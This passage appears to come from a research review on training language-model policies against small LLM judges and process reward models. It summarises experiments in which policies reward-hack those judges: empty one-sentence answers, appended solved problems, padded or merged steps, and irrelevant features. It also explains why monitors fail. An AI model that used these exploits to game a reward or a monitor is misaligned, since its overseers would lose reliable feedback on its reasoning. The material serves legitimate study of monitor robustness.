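Newer small models are better, though. The July 2025 version of Qwen3-4B outperformed the older model twice its size on both measures. Letting Qwen3-8B reason first added 6.1 points of step accuracy, but the monitor then has to write text for every verdict. Fan and colleagues found that even larger judges, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, gave +1 too often, especially to steps that people had labelled 0. A policy trained on such scores could be rewarded for repeating itself.

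### Why moderate accuracy may not be enough

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 steps, and 5% of them are wrong. A monitor flags 60% of the wrong steps and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong steps | 30 | 20 |
| 950 sound steps | 95 | 855 |

The monitor judges about 88.5% of the steps correctly, but only 30 of its 125 flags are on wrong steps. Its precision is therefore 24%, and about three out of four penalties fall on sound reasoning. Precision is this low because sound steps are so common. For half its flags to be right while it still caught 60% of errors, the monitor could flag no more than about 3% of sound steps. Precision also falls as the policy improves. If only 1% of steps are wrong, the same monitor's precision drops to about 6%.

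Long solutions make false alarms harder to avoid. If the monitor's errors are independent, a correct 20-step solution passes without a flag about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and one with a single wrong step passes about 5% of the time. A reward that requires every step to pass would therefore reject about 88% of the correct solutions and 95% of the flawed ones.

Averaging the step scores wastes only slightly less information. If we compare a correct 20-step solution with one that contains a single error, the flawed solution gets more flags 50% of the time, the correct one gets more 30% of the time, and they tie 20% of the time. This gives an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

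A 10% false-alarm rate is not unusually high. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 45.1% of correct solutions, which averaged six steps. If its false alarms were independent across steps, that would correspond to a rate of about 12% per step.

Training can still succeed with an inaccurate monitor. Reinforcement learning averages over thousands of rollouts, so if the monitor's mistakes are random, sound reasoning will still earn slightly more reward on average. Systematic mistakes don't average out. If the monitor flags any step that combines two lines of algebra, every update will discourage such steps, even correct ones. Two judges can have the same F1 even if one makes random mistakes and the other makes systematic ones, so a developer can't tell from a benchmark score alone which is safe to train on.

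### ThinkPRM: a thousand good critiques

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, studied why reasoning models do badly as judges and how little fine-tuning it takes to improve them. They first prompted open reasoning models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to check solutions from the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. Many replies contained no usable verdict. Sometimes the model tried to solve the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and sometimes it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model's accurate critiques were mostly shorter than 3,000 tokens, while many of its inaccurate ones were 7,000 or 8,000 tokens long. Changing a few words of the instruction could shift F1 by 3 or 4 points.

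ThinkPRM was an attempt to train better judges by fine-tuning on critiques that QwQ-32B-Preview wrote of solutions from PRM800K. The 1,000 critiques kept for training followed the required format, stayed within a length limit and matched the human label on every step. Selecting them took about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of those in PRM800K.

All four models improved. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained the most, more than 70 points of F1, so it must have scored below 30 beforehand. Invalid replies also became much rarer for all but the largest model, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish a critique and state a verdict rather than from better mathematics. That still helps a developer, because a monitor that returns no verdict provides no reward.

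Training PRMs to write critiques also made better use of labels. Khalifa and colleagues trained conventional PRMs, which output only a score, from the same base models on all 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM with 14 billion parameters beat its conventional counterpart by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. When the 1.5-billion-parameter version guided a 3-billion-parameter model's search for solutions to 100 MATH problems, accuracy was about 5 points (only five problems) higher than with the conventional PRM. Averaging four critiques added more than 5 points but took four times the compute.

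The step labels were important even though there were few of them, and a larger dataset filtered by final answers did not make up for their absence. In another experiment, the researchers filtered critiques only by whether the final verdict correctly judged the final answer. That gave them 128,000 critiques, but a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained on these did clearly worse than one trained on 65,000 critiques that matched the step labels.

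Khalifa and colleagues used ThinkPRM to choose between finished solutions and to guide searches, but did not train a policy against it. Two of its faults could cause problems in such training. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so they are a poor measure of how doubtful a step is. Once it has rejected one step, it also becomes more likely to reject the next ones, so an early false alarm could lower the credit for the rest of a sound solution.

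ThinkPRM writes critiques like a prompted model, but learning to score steps from step labels, however few, made it a trained PRM rather than a general-purpose judge. Better instructions, examples in the prompt or calibration of its output scores would have left the underlying model unchanged, and the developer could have given it a different task by changing the prompt. After fine-tuning, its performance on other tasks has to be tested again. Although it was trained only on maths, ThinkPRM did keep some breadth, beating the conventional PRM by 8 points at selecting answers to 86 physics questions and by 4.5 points on 200 programming problems.

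The same applies to the agent judges. Fan and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on 800 of their labelled trajectories, and its step accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. That would make it about as accurate as much larger prompted models. But each task in the benchmark has five trajectories, so unless the split kept each task's trajectories together, the model had already seen many of the test tasks during training.

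### Swapping a 20-billion-parameter judge for a 4-billion-parameter one

A judge's accuracy matters to developers because it affects the policy they train, and the most direct way to test this effect is to change only the judge. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* for an 8-billion-parameter policy that solves maths problems.

The judge works from a checklist for each problem. GPT-5 attempted each training problem several times. It then received its right and wrong attempts and the correct answer, and wrote up to eight items that separate good solutions from bad ones. An item might describe a necessary step, a typical mistake or an especially elegant idea. For the equations x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, one item describes the step of multiplying them to get 12, and another describes the mistake of losing the 2 that appears when the product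 is expanded.

During training, the judge reads the whole solution, selects the items that apply and assigns each to a numbered step. The method adds up the points for each step and compares the total with the totals for the same-numbered step in the other rollouts. It then adds the result to the usual outcome advantage. If the judge over-scores a given step by the same amount in every rollout, the comparison removes the error. The weakness is that step 3 of one solution may do something quite different from step 3 of another.

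The table shows the policy's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks. The outcome-only run used DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Reward | Judge | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | None | 67.3 |
| Outcome and one checklist score per solution | GPT-OSS-20B | 69.0 |
| Outcome and checklist scores per step | GPT-OSS-20B | 72.5 |
| Outcome and checklist scores per step | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 70.9 |
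| Outcome and checklist scores per step | Qwen3-4B | 71.0 |

Training with the 4-billion-parameter judge produced about 70% of the gain from training with the 20-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge also did better than the larger one did with a single score per solution, so in this experiment how the scores entered the update mattered more than the judge's size. About two-thirds of the gap between the two judges comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math, where the policy scored 58.5% with the small judge and 64.7% with the large one. The average difference on the other five benchmarks is 0.6 points.

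The judges differ less in computation than you would expect from their parameter counts. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models that use only 3 to 4 billion parameters per token, so they need more memory than Qwen3-4B but a similar amount of computation per token. This may be one reason Qwen3-30B-A3B did no better than Qwen3-4B.

The checklist also made the judge's job much easier. GPT-5, given the right answer, had already worked out how to solve the problem and what could go wrong. The judge only had to find those points in a solution, which is closer to comparing two texts than to checking a proof. (In SSC-GRPO, 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with GPT-4.1 on 75% to 85% of text comparisons.) Xie and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts on 664 checklist items with those of two of the researchers. The verdicts matched on 89.3% of the items, and the step numbers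 matched in 80.7% of the cases where both named a step. The researchers did not report the same check for Qwen3-4B.

They also examined the reasoning of the policy trained with the 20-billion-parameter judge. A separate judge found that 14 of the policy's 30 solutions to competition problems had a right answer and no wrong step, compared with 10 of 29 after training with a single checklist score. The accuracy results suggest that the 4-billion-parameter judge trains a comparable policy, but they don't show whether that policy's steps are equally sound.

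### Prompt format can matter as much as size

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, varied the judge's size and the form of its verdict. They trained policies of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions. These questions have no answer key, so the whole reward came from a judge, either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B, that checked each response against a list of criteria. A held-out judge, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies but played no part in the reward.

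The averages below are on a scale from 0 to 100 and cover both policies and four test sets. The judge evaluates one criterion per call in every row except the last.

| Form of the verdict | 3B judge | 20B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation, then true or false | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| True or false only | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| True or false, then explanation | 35.9 | 35.3 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
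| All criteria in one call, true or false | 32.9 | 34.8 |

The larger judge trained better policies in four of the five formats, but by at most 1.9 points. Changing the format changed the 3-billion-parameter judge's result by up to 3 points, and in its best format, the smaller judge beat the larger one using the same format.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing the explanation first can lead a weak judge to a wrong verdict. The scores for the first three rows fit that idea. But a language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't alter it, and the judge should do about as well with no explanation. Yet the policies trained without explanations scored a point lower on average than those trained with the explanation after the verdict. The difference may come from the wording of the prompt or from chance, and either would also be enough to explain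 most of the gaps between the two judges.

In *StepWiser*, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter judge did much better when it wrote a critique first. The results may differ because that judge had learned through reinforcement learning to write useful critiques. It was also checking mathematics, where working through a step can reveal an error, while a criterion such as "mentions side effects" can often be checked just by reading.

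Asking about all the criteria in one call uses the least compute, but it harmed the small judge more than the larger one. Qwen2.5-3B answered "true" more often, particularly for criteria near the start and middle of the list, while GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. A developer who uses a small monitor to save compute may therefore lose some of the saving, because the monitor needs a separate call for each criterion.

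### Ties between rollouts

The form of the verdict also determines how often two rollouts get the same reward. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a tie rate, the share of rollout pairs within a group that have identical rewards. Suppose six of the eight rollouts in a group get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. The six equal rewards make 15 tied pairs out of 28, so the tie rate is 54%.

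GRPO can still learn from this group. The advantage is +0.47 for each of the six, −0.28 for the rollout that scored 0.6, and −2.56 for the one that scored 0. The update strongly discourages the worst rollout but reinforces the top six equally, although one of them may contain much better reasoning than the others.

Ratings from 0 to 10 reduced the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. Putting all the criteria in one call increased the small judge's tie rate. On science questions, it rose from 32.5% to 57.0% with one policy and from 26.3% to 63.6% with the other. In the latter case, the share of groups whose rewards were all identical rose from 2.6% to a third.

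However, a low tie rate doesn't prove that a judge is good, since random scores would also rarely tie. When the 3-billion-parameter judge gave its verdict before its explanation, ties became more common in all four combinations of policy and subject, but the policies improved on every test. Accuracy, measured as agreement with the consensus of three larger models, was also an unreliable guide to how well a judge trains a policy. Switching GPT-OSS-20B from true-or-false verdicts to ratings lowered its agreement with that consensus in all four combinations but produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings' finer distinctions apparently made up for their lower accuracy.

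This suggests that when a monitor scores reasoning steps from two logits, it is worth keeping small differences between scores, as long as they aren't noise. A developer can check for noise with little compute by scoring the same rollouts with slightly different prompts and seeing whether the rollouts stay in the same order.

### Distilling a 32-billion-parameter verifier into 7 billion

A developer can also train a small judge to imitate a larger one. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trains policies to follow instructions with several constraints, such as a word limit or a formal tone. Code checks length, format and keywords. The reasoning model QwQ-32B reads the response and gives one yes-or-no verdict on all the other constraints together. The reward is the average of the two results.

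To replace QwQ, the researchers gathered about 130,000 instructions and responses from six models, had QwQ judge them, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on its verdicts. They report that training with this verifier gave results comparable to training with QwQ.

The swap affects only half of the reward, since the code stays the same. QwQ is also not a particularly high standard to match. In a preliminary test, it picked the better of two responses in only 48.1% of the cases where the worse one broke a constraint such as style or content. A ready-made 7-billion-parameter model might do much worse than the fine-tuned one, so the result supports small fine-tuned verifiers but not prompted ones. It does show that a developer can use the large judge once, to collect verdicts, instead of running it throughout every training run.

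### Size is not the only thing that changes

The three judge swaps point in the same direction, but none tests a process monitor, as defined here, working on its own. Peng and colleagues' verifier and Zhang and colleagues' judges assess whole responses, so they would not penalize a policy for reaching a good response through bad reasoning. Xie and colleagues' judge does assign credit to steps, but it uses a checklist prepared by a far stronger model.

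The large judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also differs from the Qwen judges in developer and training, so a gap between them could reflect either size or training. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, even the small judge had about twice as many parameters as the policies it scored. A monitor for a much stronger policy would have to find errors in solutions it could not write itself. Wang's crossed experiment, which varies both judge size and policy size, addresses part of this problem, but its judges only check final answers.

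A cleaner test would train the same starting policy in separate runs, using judges from one model family at sizes such as 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each judge would see only the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, with no checklist or reference solution. If the small judges trained policies as good as those trained by the large ones, the low scores on ProcessBench would matter much less. Until such a test is run, a developer has good reason to expect a small judge to work when a stronger model has already specified what to look for, but much less when the judge must find the errors by itself.

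## What happens when a policy is trained against a small judge?

The policy learns to write answers that the judge accepts, but its accuracy can stay flat or fall. The most direct evidence comes from Wang, who trained two small policies against judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The judges accepted more and more answers, but neither policy became noticeably better at solving the problems. Those judges graded final answers rather than steps. Results are more mixed for trained PRMs of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which score steps. Some runs collapsed within a hundred updates, while others produced better policies than training with an answer key did.

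### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which Wang first fine-tuned on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K. Eight frozen models served as judges. Each judge read a problem and a solution, without a reference answer, and answered Yes or No to whether the final answer was correct. The reward came entirely from the calibrated logits of those two words. GRPO ran for 150 to 250 updates, with two to four runs for each pair of policy and judge.

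Wang measured accuracy on 200 problems outside the training set, with the policy always choosing its most probable next token. A judge accepts an answer if its score reaches a pass mark, which Wang set before training so that 80% of correct answers would pass. The fooled fraction in the last column measures how far the judge's false-positive rate rose towards 100% during training, from 0 (no increase) to 1 (the judge accepts every wrong answer).

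| Policy | Judge | AUC before training | Accuracy, start → update 150 | Acceptance, start → update 150 | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2, 1B | 0.759 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.82 |
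| 0.5B | OLMo-2, 7B | 0.829 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 1.5B | Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.702 | 0.61 → 0.47 | not logged | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.697 | 0.61 → 0.44 | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.80 |
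| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.808 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.873 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.41 |

Training against the 1.5-billion-parameter judge reduced the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 33% to 9%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to almost all. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy stayed at 61%, and acceptance rose only from 66% to 78%.

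Averaged over runs, the largest accuracy gain for any pairing at any checkpoint was 0.037, or about seven of the 200 problems, which is roughly one standard error. Single runs gained as much as 0.085, so small improvements remain possible. Wang added this accuracy analysis after seeing the results, although he had fixed the main comparisons between judges in advance. He directed the study alone, and an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran the experiments and wrote the paper under his supervision.

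A flat result could mean that the training recipe doesn't work with any reward. To check, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward and tested the policies on 500 problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 0.054, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.096. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained 0.022, which could be chance. The smaller policy's lack of improvement is therefore not evidence against the judges, because 150 updates with the answer key hardly improved it either.

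On the original 200 problems, the smaller policy's final accuracy was 0.32 when trained with the answer key and 0.09 when trained with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The larger policy reached 0.65 with the answer key and 0.61 with the 7-billion-parameter judge, a difference of eight problems. The experiment clearly shows that weak judges do harm, but it gives a much less certain estimate of how far a good 7-billion-parameter judge falls short of an answer key.

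The training rollouts alone would have given a developer a better impression. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the share of right answers in the larger policy's rollouts rose from 51% to a peak of 74%. Rollouts are random samples, so a policy sometimes picks an improbable token and fails a problem it could solve. Training made these failures rarer, which helps anyone who samples answers at random but isn't good evidence that the policy has learned to solve new problems. When Wang tested this policy after 50 updates, its accuracy had risen by 0.23 with random sampling, but by only 0.035, which is within chance, when it always chose the most probable token. The same thing happened early in training with the answer key, so it isn't a sign of hacking.

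### What a fooled judge accepts

The accepted answers mostly looked like ordinary schoolwork. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy worked out correctly that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28. It then added them up:

5 + 8 + 28 = 31

This is the solution to which the 7-billion-parameter judge gave 0.82, although the total is 41. Everything before the last sum is right.

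Wang and an AI agent read 220 answers that the judges had accepted but the answer checker had marked as wrong, and the agent classified the first error in each. In 127 the plan was wrong, for example because the policy chose the wrong operation or left out a step. Another 54 had an arithmetic slip, and 28 misread a quantity in the question. A few were right answers that the checker had misread. Accepted wrong answers were shorter than rejected ones in 11 of the 12 pairings, so the policies hadn't learned to pad. Some judges also accepted incomplete solutions. The 0.6-billion-parameter judge accepted 97% of the wrong answers that broke off at the length limit.

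GRPO could raise the policies' reward by making the kinds of wrong answers that the judge already accepted more common, without the policies discovering any special trick. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, the pass mark that accepted 80% of right answers before training also accepted 45% of the smaller policy's wrong answers.

A held-out judge from a different model family can expose some of this hacking, but not all of it. Wang gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge did little or no better with the Llama judge than ordinary wrong answers, but those that had fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges did somewhat better.

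### Judge skill or the gap between judge and policy?

Wang designed the experiment to address a dispute about why some judges resist hacking for longer than others. One view is that this depends on the gap in capability between judge and policy. Wang cites recent work by Kenton and colleagues, who report that judge hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. The other view is that it depends on the judge's own skill, regardless of which model wrote the answers. A small monitor that works today will fail once the policy surpasses it if the first view is right, but a sufficiently good one might be able to supervise a much stronger policy if the second is.

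Testing this requires pairings in which the two views predict different results. Wang measured a judge's skill by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, and defined the gap as

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A larger gap means that the judge is further ahead of the policy, so on the gap view the policy should fool it later and less often. Wang chose two comparisons before running the 3-billion-parameter judge:

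| Pairing | Gap | Updates until the fooled fraction reached 0.5 | Later fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the pairing with the larger gap between judge and policy did worse. The 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of its policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge was, yet it failed 3.5 times sooner. This contradicts the view that a larger gap helps and fits the idea that a better judge takes longer to fail.

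The results across all twelve pairings are less decisive. The rank correlation between a judge's AUC and its later fooled fraction is −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14, so judges with a higher AUC tended to be fooled less. The gap's correlation with the fooled fraction is −0.30, and its interval includes zero. But the interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so Wang can't rule out that they are equal. Neither measure's correlation with how soon hacking began is distinguishable from zero.

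More runs of the same pairings would do little to separate the explanations. Wang used only two policies, and for each policy, the gap is a rescaled AUC minus a constant. The smaller policy's seven judges therefore rank in the same order by gap as by AUC, and so do the larger policy's five. Only the difference between the two policies can separate the explanations. The AUC, used here to measure the judge's skill, also depends partly on the policy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored 0.844 on the smaller policy's answers and 0.808 on the larger policy's.

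There is also no test of a judge clearly weaker than its policy, the case that matters most for the gap view. The only judge smaller than its policy, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, solved 58.5% of the held-out problems itself, against 61% for the policy, so the two were about equally capable. This judge was fooled about as thoroughly as the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, so there is no sign that the gap had an effect. But both fooled fractions were close to 1, which left little room for a difference.

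Size alone is a poor guide to how well a judge resists being fooled. Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less, but judges of similar size from different families had very different results. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.37 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 0.85 with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge. Their AUCs differed much less, at 0.885, 0.842 and 0.829 respectively.

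### From whole answers to steps

None of these judges scored individual steps, so applying Wang's results to process monitors is an inference. The mechanism is the part most likely to carry over. If a frozen judge approves some bad steps before training, the policy can exploit those errors, regardless of the question in the prompt.

A process monitor could do a quite different amount of damage than Wang's judges, because it usually works alongside an outcome reward and they did not. In a group with both right and wrong rollouts, an answer key would have counteracted the smaller policy's fall to 9%. If every rollout is wrong, a monitor whose scores are simply added to the outcome reward determines the update alone, as Wang's judges did. Scoring steps may also make the judge's task easier, since a judge that only has to check "5 + 8 + 28 = 31" doesn't need to follow the rest of the solution.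 But a ten-step solution gives the policy ten places to find a weakness in the judge, and the policy can often influence where the steps begin and end.

### Near-perfect scores on problems the policy can't solve

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on AIME 2024 competition problems. The reward came entirely from a trained PRM, either a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model or a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

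Under the Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%. Under the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped solving problems and answered each one with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. This sentence scored well because the PRM is designed to detect the first wrong step, and the sentence contains no errors. Cheng and colleagues found a similar result in PURE, where a polite opening earned a high score without a solution.

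Under the Skywork PRM, the policy kept writing full solutions, so the researchers could ask what the extra reward was for. They had solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics, then scored them again:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the PRM score by 0.395, and rewording the solutions removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this share to style. Hardly any answers were right, so the other 57% could as easily come from incorrect content that the PRM scores highly as from better reasoning. The 43% is approximate because the comparison has no reworded solutions from before training, which would show how much rewording alone lowers a score.

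The set-up was close to a worst case. A 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve almost none of these problems, so there was very little good reasoning for any judge to reward, and no answer key constrained the policy. An outcome reward would also have taught the policy very little, but it wouldn't have rewarded an empty sentence.

### Exploiting the way steps are counted

Stronger judges have similar problems if the policy can exploit the reward formula. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM on the majority verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter model, without human labels or known answers. The PRM writes a critique of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. It scored a 7-billion-parameter policy, about half its size.

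At first the reward was the PRM's final verdict, and the policy learned to exploit it within 50 to 100 updates. It attempted the given problem, then added a different problem that it had solved correctly. The PRM judged the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. The researchers stopped this with format rules. A solution earned no reward unless it contained exactly one marked answer and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer.

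Adding step scores gave the policy new ways to exploit the reward. One formula gave 60% of the reward for the verdict and 40% for the share of steps that the PRM marked as correct. Like any average of step scores, this share rises when a solution contains more easy steps, and the policy learned to add them. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps after 80 updates to 39 steps after 270, with simple additions spread over several lines. The PRM also became worse at finding errors as solutions grew longer.

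A different formula had the opposite effect, and the policy began to put its whole solution in a single step. Each correct step earned 1 divided by the number of steps in its solution, and the method compared every step with all the steps in the other rollouts. A correct step in a ten-step solution therefore earned 0.1, while a whole solution written as one step could earn 1. Both formulas used the same PRM, so the very long solutions and the one-step ones came mainly from how the reward was calculated, which a better judge would not have fixed.

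Training worked well with the format rules in place and only the final verdict as the reward. The policy averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% after training with an answer key and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. Random rewards gave no improvement. The policy's lead was about as large when Rahman and colleagues averaged 16 sampled answers per problem, so it probably doesn't depend on a few lucky answers.

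These results show that training with a judge that has no answer key can produce a better policy, which didn't happen with Wang's judges. But Rahman and colleagues' judge was larger, was trained for the task and wrote out its checks. The written critiques seem to have mattered. A version of the PRM that marked steps without explaining its verdicts scored slightly higher on ProcessBench (67.5 against 65.7), but the policy trained with it reached only 44.1%.

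The researchers also tried rewarding agreement between rollouts directly, without a PRM. The policy matched the answer-key version at first, but after 150 updates it collapsed, having learned to give the same wrong answer every time. This failure is expected when the reward checks consistency without an answer key.

### A PRM without labels that was harder to exploit

In one comparison, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, found that a PRM trained with human labels was easier to exploit than one trained without them. This suggests that better labels don't necessarily make a PRM harder to exploit. The researchers started from a general-purpose 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and gave it solutions with a plus or minus sign after each step. They used the probability it assigned to those signs to score how plausible each location was for the first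 error. They then trained a PRM to choose locations that scored well across several solutions at once, without step labels or an answer key. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same solutions with human labels.

They used both PRMs in PURE's training method, which scores a solution by its worst step. The table shows average accuracy (%) on three maths benchmarks.

| Policy | Answer key only | PRM with human labels only | PRM without labels only |
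|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8 (before hacking) | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | collapsed | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | collapsed | 48.6 (before hacking) |

The 7-billion-parameter maths policy collapsed in under 50 updates when trained against the PRM that used human labels. Both maths policies completed training against the PRM trained without labels, with no sign of hacking. That PRM did fail with the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter policy, so it was harder to exploit but not immune. Two of the figures in the table come from checkpoints that a developer could have chosen only by noticing the hacking in time.

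This complicates Wang's finding that policies take longer to hack more accurate judges. The PRM without labels averages about 48 on ProcessBench, well below the 56.5 of the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels. Wang limits his conclusion to judges without special training, and cites a study in which policies still hacked more accurate verifiers, especially fine-tuned ones. Gadetsky and colleagues haven't established why their PRM was more robust. It may benefit from staying close to the general model's own judgement, in which case prompted monitors could share the advantage. Their main comparison doesn't include the obvious test, which is to train a policy against the same 14-billion-parameter model used as a plain prompted judge.

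### Training against verifiers with known faults

In all these experiments, researchers had to infer from wrong answers that the judge had been fooled. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can score the policy's reasons exactly. A set of security rules allows or blocks a software agent's action according to ten features, such as the tool it tries to use and the user's role. The policy has to explain each decision by naming the features that decided it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the program can try them all and work out which features decide each case.

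Suppose the tool and the role alone are enough to block a request. An explanation that names just those two features gets full marks. One that names eight features, including those two, covers everything relevant (a recall of 1), but only a quarter of the features it names are relevant (a precision of 0.25). The exact reward is mainly the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so the second explanation gets 0.4.

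The researchers then degraded the verifier in various ways. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each version for 150 updates, while the exact program scored every rollout in the background. The policy's true score started at 0.731.

| What the verifier did | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Scored the reasons exactly | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Worked from outdated rules, with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
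| Used a language model to find the named features | 0.865 |
| Misread 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Misread 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checked only the decision to allow or block | 0.714 |
| Ignored precision and rewarded recall | 0.692 |
| Checked only that the named features were enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

(Two numbers mean two runs.)

The last two verifiers don't penalise irrelevant features, and the policy learned to name more of them. In the second run with the last verifier, the average number of features named rose from about five to nearly nine. In the first run, that verifier's score on new cases reached 0.940, while the true score was 0.667. This resembles the padding with true sentences that Nie and colleagues had to penalise, but the explanations didn't get longer, so a length penalty would have missed it.

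Checking only the decision failed for a different reason. The policy already got nearly every decision right, so in 137 of the 150 updates all the rollouts in a group earned the same reward and the policy learned nothing. With random errors, the policy ended up worse than it started. A 15% chance of misreading each of ten features affects about 80% of explanations. These errors may average out eventually, but 150 updates were apparently too few at that rate.

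A developer can look for such faults before training. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each verifier pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often it preferred the worse one, with a tie counting as half. They call this the selection error. For a judge that only has to tell right answers from wrong ones, it equals 1 minus the AUC, so Wang's 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges would have had selection errors of roughly 0.3 and 0.12. The researchers also recorded whether a verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average. Across 13 runs, the loss in true score was approximately

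loss = k × selection error × share of updates with untied rewards

with k = 1.81 for verifiers that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. At a selection error of 0.2, with ties making half of the updates useless, the loss would be about 0.18 for an over-generous verifier and 0.08 for an over-strict one. The explanation they offer is that an over-strict verifier withholds credit from good explanations and wastes some of the training, but an over-generous one can pay the policy for a bad habit.

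The numbers in this formula don't transfer well to other setups. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software, hardware and models, the last verifier in the table did harm in all ten comparisons, seven times by more than two standard errors. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. Overly lenient verifiers again seemed to do more harm for the same selection error, though the estimate was very imprecise. It therefore makes sense to worry more about the bad steps a small monitor approves than about the good ones it rejects, as long as false alarms don't overwhelm the signal.

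The language-model judge, Claude Haiku, looked risky at first because it scored the untrained policy's explanations at 0.884, above the true 0.731. Its selection error over the full range of test explanations was only 0.09, and the policy trained with it did as well as those trained with the exact verifier. This is encouraging for the audit, but the result comes from one run, and the judge's task was easy because it only had to identify which features an explanation named, while a program with the right answers handled the rest of the scoring.

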